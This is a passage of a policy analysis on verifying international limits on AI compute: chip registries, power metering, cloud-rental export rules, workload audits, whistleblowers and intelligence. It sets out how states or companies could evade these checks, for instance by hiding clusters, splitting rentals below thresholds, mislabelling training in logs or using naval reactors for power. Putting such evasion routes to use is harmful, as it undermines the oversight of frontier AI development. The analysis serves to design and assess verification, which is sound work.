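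### Chips and electricity across a country

A verifier can add up the same figures for a whole country and make two comparisons. The first compares declared chips with the chips suppliers delivered. Under MIRI's draft agreement, as Scher and colleagues describe it, national authorities would check declared clusters against complete distribution records, including purchases by universities. Outsiders without these records cannot yet trace many chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million were attributed to China, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If those 3.36 million were all H100s, they would need about 4 GW.

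The second comparison is between the power that all of these chips should need and the electricity that data centres use. Even the power needed is uncertain, because estimates of total compute differ. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported sales of more than 15 million H100e worldwide, needing over 10 GW. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate from April implies a stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025.

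Epoch AI's data on individual sites can't resolve this, because Epoch calculates those sites' share of the world's AI computing power by dividing by its own count of chips sold. Using that share to estimate a world total would return the same chip count. An independent check needs electricity data from another source.

National electricity data is much too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. Vercellino and colleagues cite an estimate that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 20 GW on average. They also cite a review of 258 estimates of data-centre energy use, which found wide variation in both the rigour of the methods and the results. A hidden cluster of 30,000 H100s would draw 36 MW, so to notice it the verifier would need to know the US data-centre total, which includes ordinary computing, to within 0.2%. The AI load that could mask such a cluster will soon be far larger, since Epoch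 AI expects US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

The calculation works better on a small part of the grid. Parshall describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro looked for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering each local line with the total on its customers' meters. At the peak, about 4,000 illegal sites each drew roughly as much power as 16 H100s with cooling. The utility cut annual theft by more than 80%.

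This precedent is encouraging, but the growers were detected because they bypassed their meters, which left a gap between the power supplied and the power billed. A hidden cluster inside a factory that pays its electricity bill would leave no such gap. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s would make up less than a fifth of the load at about 235,000 US sites.

### Errors that every site shares

Adding up estimates for many sites reduces the percentage error from independent errors, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Suppose a country declares two million H100s at 100 equal sites, which together draw 2.4 GW. If the verifier's estimate for each site has an independent error of 15%, the error in the total is 15% divided by the square root of 100, or 1.5%. This is 36 MW, the power drawn by 30,000 H100s.

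An error shared by every site doesn't shrink as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's 14% allowance for switches and similar equipment could introduce such an error, because it applies to all types of chip and is based on expert advice and the design of one Nvidia rack. If the true figure were 10%, every power prediction would be 3.6% too high. Across the country, that would leave about 87 MW, enough to run 72,000 undeclared H100s while every site appeared to match its declaration. Splitting the same chips between 1,000 sites would cut the independent error to about 0.5% but leave the shared error at 3.6%.

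A heatwave, a wrong assumption about how hard the chips work, or a fault in a widely used meter could also cause shared errors. Comparing two meters of the same model may not reveal such a fault because, as Parshall notes, errors common to both, such as those from shared firmware, cancel out when one reading is subtracted from the other.

The best remedy is probably to measure a few sites thoroughly and use the results to correct the predictions for all the others. The verifier should choose those sites, since an owner could offer only the ones where everything is in order.

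### Deciding where to inspect

With limited inspections, a verifier could start with the sites where the mismatch is largest relative to the expected error. Scher and colleagues expect remote sensing to detect major discrepancies at declared sites, which seems realistic. If Megaspeed had declared all its imported GPUs at its known sites, the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's count would have meant roughly 80 MW of missing load, assuming that most were Blackwells. A site meter would have shown that gap whenever the owner claimed to be running at full capacity. This would have given inspectors a good reason to inspect the hardware, though it wouldn't have revealed where the missing chips were.

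Small clusters are harder to detect. The 3,300 H100s that might be enough for a dangerous training run in two years would add 4 MW to a 120 MW site, well within the error of any method that relies on predicting the load. Meters on every branch could reveal them. But the same computing power from Rubin chips would need only about 1.1 MW, slightly less than the margin of error even with those meters. And if the owner put the chips in a building that the verifier didn't know about, their power would never pass through the declared site's meters.

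## Knowing where chips are and knowing what they compute

Counting chips and searching for data centres limit what a country can hide, but not what it does with the chips it has declared. Even if a verifier had a complete chip registry and a perfect map of the world's data centres, a company with 30,000 registered H100s could spend 96 days on a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations. Every chip would stay in its rack and pass its location checks, and the site would draw the power expected of a busy cluster.

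### Possession, location, control and use

Rented chips show the problem most clearly. A Malaysian cloud company could buy 5,000 H100s, register them and install them in a declared building near Kuala Lumpur. It could then rent them all to a foreign AI developer that is not allowed to buy such chips itself. The developer's engineers would log in from abroad, upload their data and start training without ever visiting the building.

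| Question | Answer in this example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Possession: who holds the chips? | The Malaysian company | Registry, invoices |
| Location: where are they? | In the declared building | Inspections, location attestation |
| Control: who decides what they run? | The foreign developer | Rental contracts, account and payment records |
| Use: what do they compute? | A training run of 10^25 operations, which takes 58 days | Workload verification |

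An inspector who arrived on day 30 could check all 5,000 chips and find nothing wrong, because the registry entries are accurate. Control of the chips can pass abroad as soon as someone opens an account, without the trucks and customs papers needed to move the chips themselves.

Knowing who controls chips doesn't tell you what they compute. A barred developer might be running a shop's chatbot, while a fully licensed customer trains a model that a treaty forbids. Enforcing export controls mainly requires evidence of who controls the chips, since the purpose is to keep computing power from particular users, whereas verifying a treaty that caps training requires evidence of what the chips are used for.

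### Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly did not cover this kind of rental. BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the cloud fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's advanced chips, but could rent the same chips from a local cloud company without one. BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had.

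Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August. Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, had drawn attention to the gap. In early November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota, which presumably means most of their capacity must go to other customers. The Business Times then reported that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity abroad, and that smaller AI companies were considering deals in South-East Asia.

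The BIS rule of 19 November closed much of the gap. Its stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using US chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). But its threshold of about 760 H100s applies whether the chips are used for training or anything else. BIS can't see what the chips are computing, so it regulates the supply of chips and expects sellers and operators to investigate who owns their customers. Renters could presumably hide behind shell companies, as smugglers do.

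The threshold counts data centres together only if they are linked, so forty unlinked ones could each stay just below it and together rent out 30,000 H100s. Training one model across them might count as linking them, but someone would have to notice that this was happening. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up their work to avoid regulation. That should be easier for one provider looking at its own customers than for forty that don't share records.

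A week after the rule took effect, chip sellers were reportedly going further than it required, telling cloud companies that they would supply no GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A total ban is simpler to check than a limit of 760 chips, because the seller needs only a customer list and no measurements. A ban may also push some demand back towards smuggling. Downing reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for racks with Nvidia's B300 chips.

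### Ways to check the work itself

The simplest form of workload verification is a log of chip-hours. The operator records which account used which chips, for how long and for what purpose, and the verifier checks that the entries add up to the hours the cluster could supply. Cloud companies already keep much of this information to bill their customers. But the operator can mislabel an entry, so a training run might appear as customer service.

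To catch false entries, a verifier can re-run a random sample of the logged work on a small computer cluster that both sides trust. As with missing chips, about 300 checks are enough if 1% of the entries are false. The verifier should weight the sample by chip-hours, because a single entry could cover a month of training. Repeating the whole month would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier would repeat only short stretches of it. Baker and colleagues say that recognising code and data designed to pass such a partial check is an unsolved problem.

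Re-running also can't reveal work that never entered the log. Monitoring a cluster's network traffic helps with this, because a secret training run isn't much use if its results can't leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that goes in and out:

1. A device on the cables computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the encrypted traffic and gives it to the verifier.
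2. The operator keeps the data, so the verifier learns nothing about its contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the traffic at random, and the operator has to produce data that matches the fingerprint.
4. A secure system checks whether the declared work explains that data.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a measure of how well the declared model and recorded input explain the output. If they predict nearly every word, there is little room to smuggle out anything else. None of this helps find chips that the verifier doesn't know about. The fingerprinting paper puts undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope, just as a chip registry doesn't cover how the chips are used.

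A cruder approach is to limit the connections between chips. Training normally needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart therefore explored whether networking equipment could enforce a bandwidth limit low enough to prevent training but high enough to run finished models. Training methods that need little communication between chips weaken this idea, because the limit would have to be thousands of times tighter to stop them.

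Reinforcement learning is also hard to tell apart from serving customers, because much of it consists of a model generating answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests re-checking outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity remains for hidden data. It guesses that governments would need about a year to introduce such measures, and that developers would then need at least a year to work around them. The guess about developers assumes that AI isn't rapidly speeding up the research, but governments may want an agreement precisely when it is.

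Secure hardware could give the most direct evidence of what a chip computes. A chip can run a job in a protected area and sign a record of the code it ran. Nvidia's H100 has a version of this, built to protect customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the technology still needs research before a regulator or treaty body could depend on it. China would also have to trust the security of chips designed in the United States, and the United States would have to trust the security of Huawei's.

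| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour logs | Who used the chips, for how long, and the stated purpose | Usable now if the operator is honest |
| Re-running samples | Whether the logged work produced the logged results | Closer for serving than for training |
| Traffic monitoring | Whether unexplained data left the cluster | Published designs that still need building and testing |
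| Limits on links | That the chips can't easily train together | Perhaps a year to introduce, with doubts about newer training methods |
| Secure hardware | What code a chip ran | On sale for data protection, not ready for treaties |

Sensors on the equipment could supplement these methods, but the research is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check a chip's declared work from its electric current, including when training is hidden among normal service. The measurements come from only one chip model, Nvidia's H200, in a specially instrumented setup.

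More people are working on compute verification than a few years ago. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on it in May 2026 (*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026)). Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that operators could fit to existing data centres, and invites specialists to point out errors in the draft. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of that paper recommends starting with checks on running models, and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

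The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. That is plausible for a company that lets outsiders inspect its records, but the assessment by Baker and colleagues seems more realistic for a state determined to evade verification. They expect that evaders could get around both on-chip features and external devices until the research has advanced substantially. Of the available methods, they think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soonest.

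### A proposal to audit how companies use compute

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published a detailed plan for using logs on 17 November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow AI development without switching chips off. A company would spend less of its compute on making models more capable and more on serving customers. To show that it was doing so, it would go through four steps:

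1. It logs all its compute in GPU-hours. Each entry records the user, the type of chip and the time, along with the code and datasets for research, or the model and amount of text for a model in use.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes around 30 randomly sampled projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
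4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example of a company under no limits, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, and another 2% goes to customer requests that later feed into training. Under a slowdown, the combined share would fall from 66% to 20%.

The random sample is a sensible check. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless research, measured by compute, improves capabilities, there is a 96% chance that the 30 sampled projects include at least one that does. But the auditor still has to recognise it, and the sample covers only 4% of the company's compute in the example. Another 7% is idle, according to the company. If those chips were secretly being used for training, a power meter might reveal it, but descriptions of research projects would not.

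Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Two of their main worries are compute that a company uses elsewhere and capabilities research under a misleading label, either of which can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They argue that additional measures could hold an audit's error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure, though this figure is a forecast and doesn't come from an actual audit.

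It may also be too low for a treaty. Dean and Larsen want companies to face legal liability for false disclosures, which could work well within one country. Under a treaty, the government responsible for punishing a false disclosure might be the one that ordered it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic limits to international ones if possible, but the auditors would then face a much stronger opponent.

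### Six per cent of one company, one per cent of the world

An error of 6% sounds much worse than the 0.1% to 1.4% that AI Futures Project estimates China could hide in its Plan A scenario. But the two percentages have different bases. The hoard is a share of the world's AI chips, while the audit error concerns the compute one company uses. If the 6% means a share of the company's total compute, the comparison depends on the size of the company. These figures use the scenario's world stock of 200 million H100e:

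| Company's share of world compute | 6% of its compute | As a share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 300,000 H100e | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.2 million H100e | 0.6% |
| 12.5% | 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% |
| 25% | 3 million H100e | 1.5% |

The median estimate for the hoard is about 1.5 million H100e, which equals 6% of the compute of a company with an eighth of the world's total. For a smaller company, the hoard is the larger problem. The same threshold applies to a government that could direct several companies, based on their combined share. Six percent of all declared compute would be 12 million H100e, but no single evader could use all of it.

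The two quantities also differ in kind. An evader can use a hoarded chip around the clock but needs a hidden building for it. Mislabelled chip-hours come with power, cooling and staff, but the evader has to get them past a new audit every two weeks. Some of the 6% would be honest disagreement about what counts as capabilities research. One big training run should also be easier to notice in a log than hundreds of small experiments, so the error for a rule on large runs might be well below 6%.

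Even so, use can easily become the binding layer. An evader can choose between hidden chips and declared ones, so:

largest violation likely to go unnoticed = the larger of the largest hidden project and the declared compute that the evader can misuse

If the evader can combine hidden chips with misused declared ones, its compute for forbidden work is the sum of the two. In the earlier example, a country with 50,000 hidden H100s and two million declared H100e could misuse 2% of the declared chips. If it could misuse 6%, it would have 120,000 H100e for forbidden work from that route alone, and eliminating its hidden chips would not reduce that amount. At an audit error of 2.5%, it could misuse 50,000 H100e of declared chips, the same amount as its hidden stock.

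### If the chips are switched off

All of this assumes that the declared chips keep running, but MIRI's draft agreement would not always allow that. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor chip use on site and re-run declared work. If these methods couldn't give sufficient assurance, the owner would have to power the chips off, and inspectors would keep verifying that they stayed off.

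Checking that a chip is off is far easier than checking what it computes. The verifier doesn't need the owner's code or model, and servers that are off should draw no power. Even idle servers would be noticeable, since 5,000 idle H100s draw about 1.1 MW. If every declared chip is off, only hidden projects could still be running, so chip accounting and facility detection again become the main safeguards.

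Most proposals stop short of that. Scher and colleagues want to let existing services such as ChatGPT continue, so some chips would stay on and need checking. The number that can safely do so depends on the quality of the checks:

declared compute that can stay on = tolerable misuse ÷ share that can escape the checks

If the verifier can tolerate 30,000 H100e of misuse and 6% can escape detection, one country could keep 500,000 H100e running, about 1% of the roughly 45 million in the world today. If the tolerable amount falls to 3,300 H100e, as it might within two years, only 55,000 could keep running. Better workload verification would be very valuable to the companies that own the chips, since reducing the error from 6% to 1% would let them run six times as many.

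Switching chips off also makes counting them more important. No customer would complain if chips disappeared from a powered-down hall, and chips without power couldn't respond to a location check. Inspectors would have to seal the racks and keep returning to count the chips, or watch them being destroyed.

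## State evaders and private evaders

A company that wants to hide a data centre has to deal with a planning office, an electricity supplier and a bank, which each keep their own records. A government can tell these organisations what to record. Whether chip accounting or facility detection limits a hidden project therefore depends partly on who runs it.

The table compares a major state such as the United States or China, a smaller state that makes no AI chips, a company acting against its own government, and a company whose government quietly protects it.

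| | Major state | Smaller state | Company on its own | Protected company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Can divert, hoard or seize them in large numbers | Has to import them | Has bought most of them on record | As for any company, with help from customs officials |
| Domestic production | Some | None | None | Whatever its country makes |
| Grid and land records | Can falsify them | Can falsify them | Has to file them with others | Officials overlook false ones |
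| Power to silence staff | Secrecy laws, surveillance, prison | The same | Contracts, dismissal | Contracts, and officials who ignore complaints |
| Budget | Tens of billions of dollars | Varies widely | Varies widely | Varies, perhaps with subsidies |
| Exposure to inspection | Can delay or refuse | Can refuse, but exporters may stop selling to it | Police can enter with a warrant | Home inspectors look away |
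| Likely binding layer | Facility detection, once it has a hoard | Chip accounting | Facility detection | Chip accounting by foreigners |

### Policing companies at home

Scher and Thiergart think that watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but not for an agreement between states. The first claim seems right for large projects. 404 Media describes how Epoch AI's researchers, who have no power to demand information, find American data centres with the help of building permits and other local legal documents. A government can also order a utility to hand over its bills, or a cloud company to say who rented its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a secret data centre. A home government could send its ordinary factory inspectors, while a foreign one would need permission.

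In the earlier example, a state could run 340,000 H100e when a search had a 1% chance of finding each site of 5,000 H100e. If a government's powers at home raise that chance to 30%, a company that wants at least a 50% chance of staying hidden can run only one such site. The percentages are guesses, but Scher and Thiergart's distinction relies on a gap of this kind.

Even so, 5,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 operations in 58 days. Under these assumptions, watching data centres would enforce a domestic limit of 10^26 fairly well and a limit of 10^25 poorly. It also wouldn't stop a company from mislabelling work at a declared site.

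### When the evader controls the records

Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the access they need. Satellites need no permission, aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. A state can refuse the last two or, perhaps worse, agree to power monitoring and supply false electricity data.

A state may not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A 50 MW reactor could run about 40,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling, and there would be no electricity bill to examine. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts, though with difficulty. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the US government could support an openly built 7.4 GW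 cluster by using emergency powers to redirect generating equipment and electricity. The generating capacity might cost about $8 billion. A major state is therefore more likely to be limited by where it can hide chips than by the cost of powering them.

False records must still match records the state doesn't control, such as a foreign supplier's sales ledger. States also differ in what they can order firms to do. Friedman notes that American laboratories and data centres are privately owned and can take complaints to court, whereas China can direct its firms more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits. If so, a covert American project might leak more easily than a Chinese one, and China would have less to fear from a weak agreement.

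A smaller state can falsify its own records just as freely, but it has to get its chips from abroad. If it has diverted 20,000 H100e but could hide 340,000, only better chip accounting would shrink its project. Relying on finding the building would be unwise. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the United States discovered Israel's secret nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, two years or more after the vast excavation and construction work began, which is about as long as it takes to build a data centre.

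A company protected by its government is difficult to verify, whether by finding data centres or by counting chips. The government can certify false declarations, so foreign verifiers need evidence from outside the country. The seller's records may provide that evidence if the company uses imported chips. If the chips are made domestically, foreign verifiers face much the same problem as with a major state.

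Protecting a private evader also gives the government somebody to blame. Under the earlier deterrence formula, a state that would lose three times what it might gain is deterred once it expects a 25% chance of being caught. If it can halve its loss by calling the project a private crime, the chance has to reach 40% to deter it.

### People who might talk

An evader needs people to falsify records, and a hidden cluster also needs builders, technicians and researchers. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as ways to learn from these people. They counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as data-centre staff.

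If each of 300 people has an independent 0.5% chance per year of telling the verifier, there is a 78% chance that at least one does so within a year. With 50 people, the chance is 22%. Nobody knows the real rate, and an evader can lower it by choosing loyal people and telling each of them very little.

AI may also shrink the team. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be needed even if AI did all the engineering, for example to run the organisation and maintain the buildings. They suggest training the AIs that do the engineering to report violations. An evader could remove that training, but the people who did so would then know about the violation. According to one reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, covert projects are much more worrying if an agreement starts after AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

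A secure phone line isn't much use to an employee whose office and computer are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits in person:

1. The monitored organisation sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured.
2. Every visit lasts equally long, so that nobody can pick out a whistleblower by the time spent inside.
3. Employees check their employer's declarations about their own work and privately report anything false.

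The organisation could send impostors to interviews or leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues would check identities against publications and social media, and test whether the employees have the knowledge their jobs require. They say more reliable lie detectors would strengthen interviews, but don't recommend developing them because they could be abused. A member of the Plan A team, by contrast, counts on better lie detectors to help rule out covert projects by 2040.

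*Article X*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, sets out legal protections for whistleblowers. It would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stops someone from reporting a violation, and ban retaliation against whistleblowers, their families and close associates. Other countries would offer them asylum and safe travel documents. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. These protections are weakest in a state that is hiding a data centre, which is where whistleblowers need them most. Such a state may also be willing to imprison them secretly, and asylum helps only those who can leave the country.

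The evidence on whistleblowers is mixed. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled cases from public lists of notable whistleblowing between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least two thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years, much longer than the 96 days of the example training run.

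The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often others stay silent. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American, which makes them a poor guide to China. Government bodies accounted for 43% of the cases, so working for a state doesn't always keep people quiet. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, protection, and rewards of perhaps 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. That works when a company pays a fine, but a treaty might need another way to fund rewards for exposing a state.

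### How far to trust spies

Intelligence agencies don't need the suspect's cooperation, and some appear to have assessed nuclear programmes well. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes and found that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European ones were wrong about half the time. The 90% is less impressive if many of the estimates concerned countries that weren't trying to build a bomb, because those estimates would be easier to get right.

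Since the 1960s, agencies had also underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it, which is the worse error for a verifier. They did worse on large programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports, so a smaller state's chip purchases may not be easy to follow. Stricter international inspections tended to go with better intelligence, even when inspectors checked only declared sites.

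Human sources can supply information that satellites can't. Hvylya's *CIA Defectors Enable Stuxnet, the Iran Deal and the 2025 Air Strikes* relays a New Yorker interview with Gary Samore, who worked on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Samore said the CIA's knowledge was so thorough, down to blueprint-level detail, that the negotiators were confident the deal covered all of Iran's enrichment. He couldn't trace any particular detail to an individual defector.

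According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, most spies in the early nuclear programmes acted out of ideology, and the wartime American project could not be selective about whom it hired. A covert AI project with a smaller team could be more selective. States also learn to hide their programmes. Between 1945 and 1970, the Soviet Union ran an elaborate campaign to keep the West from learning about its nuclear programme, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article published by the CIA. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) argues that AI will flood technical intelligence with noise and disinformation, which makes human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate.

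A critic of Plan A put the chance of spies uncovering a covert project at over 70%, an opinion given with no calculation and no time limit. If the figure were 70% over ten years at constant risk, the chance of discovery would be about 11% in the first year and 3% during a 96-day training run. An agency might also be unable to prove what it knew without exposing its source, and other governments may remember the exaggerated claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

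### Would frightened states cheat?

The same critic doubted that the United States or China would try to build a dangerous system in secret, since neither would want to if both feared AI enough to shut down their chip industries. The reply was that each could still gain power over the other by developing AI further than was good for both.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state secretly builds an AI slightly above the agreed limit. The extra power benefits the cheat by 10 and harms its rival by 10, while the added risk of disaster harms each of them by 4. The cheat gains 6 and the rival loses 14, so together they are worse off by 8. Both therefore have good reason to sign a ban, but each also has a reason to break it. If the added risk harmed each of them by 12, the cheat would lose by cheating. But states that frightened would probably agree on a lower limit, and the harm from the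 risk of going slightly above that one might again be only 4.

Another answer was that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. That may be true, but it is a reason to trust a country's honour and has little to do with fear of AI.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that China would have strong incentives to accept a reciprocal slowdown if the United States moved first and offered an audit. This plausibly explains why China might sign, but it is less help in predicting whether China would comply later. Friedman objects that a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, and that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. In a discussion hosted by AI Futures Project, one commenter considered a case in which both governments learned a very efficient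 way to build superintelligence. Each would have to refrain from using it while knowing that the other could secretly use it, which requires much more fear than signing the original agreement.

The argument from fear therefore gives reason to expect fewer attempts at evasion, but it is a poor substitute for verification. It hardly applies to a company that thinks its own system is safe.

### Separate checks on companies and governments

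States can falsify the records that a regime for catching companies relies on, but a regime built to catch states may be too slow and cumbersome to use against companies. Under *Article X*, a challenge inspection would need a majority vote of the treaty's executive council, and each country would face at most 20 a year. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Few governments would use one of those 20 inspections on a start-up with 1,000 chips, which a domestic regulator could visit instead.

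An agreement could use two tiers, with each government policing its own companies and an international body checking the governments. The international body would have to re-inspect some company sites, because national officials might be protecting the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Foreign inspectors could visit sites at random. If officials in a country with 1,000 declared sites have covered up violations at 5% of them, inspectors would need to visit about 60 sites for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of those with a violation, while 20 visits would give them a 64% chance. The agreement would therefore need a quota of routine visits on top of the challenge inspections, and the inspectors would have to recognise a violation that the home officials had helped to disguise.

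At an assumed $200,000 per visit, 60 visits would cost each country $12 million a year, far less than the price of a single large data centre. Governments would probably object more to letting a rival's inspectors into company sites that their own officials had already approved than to the cost.
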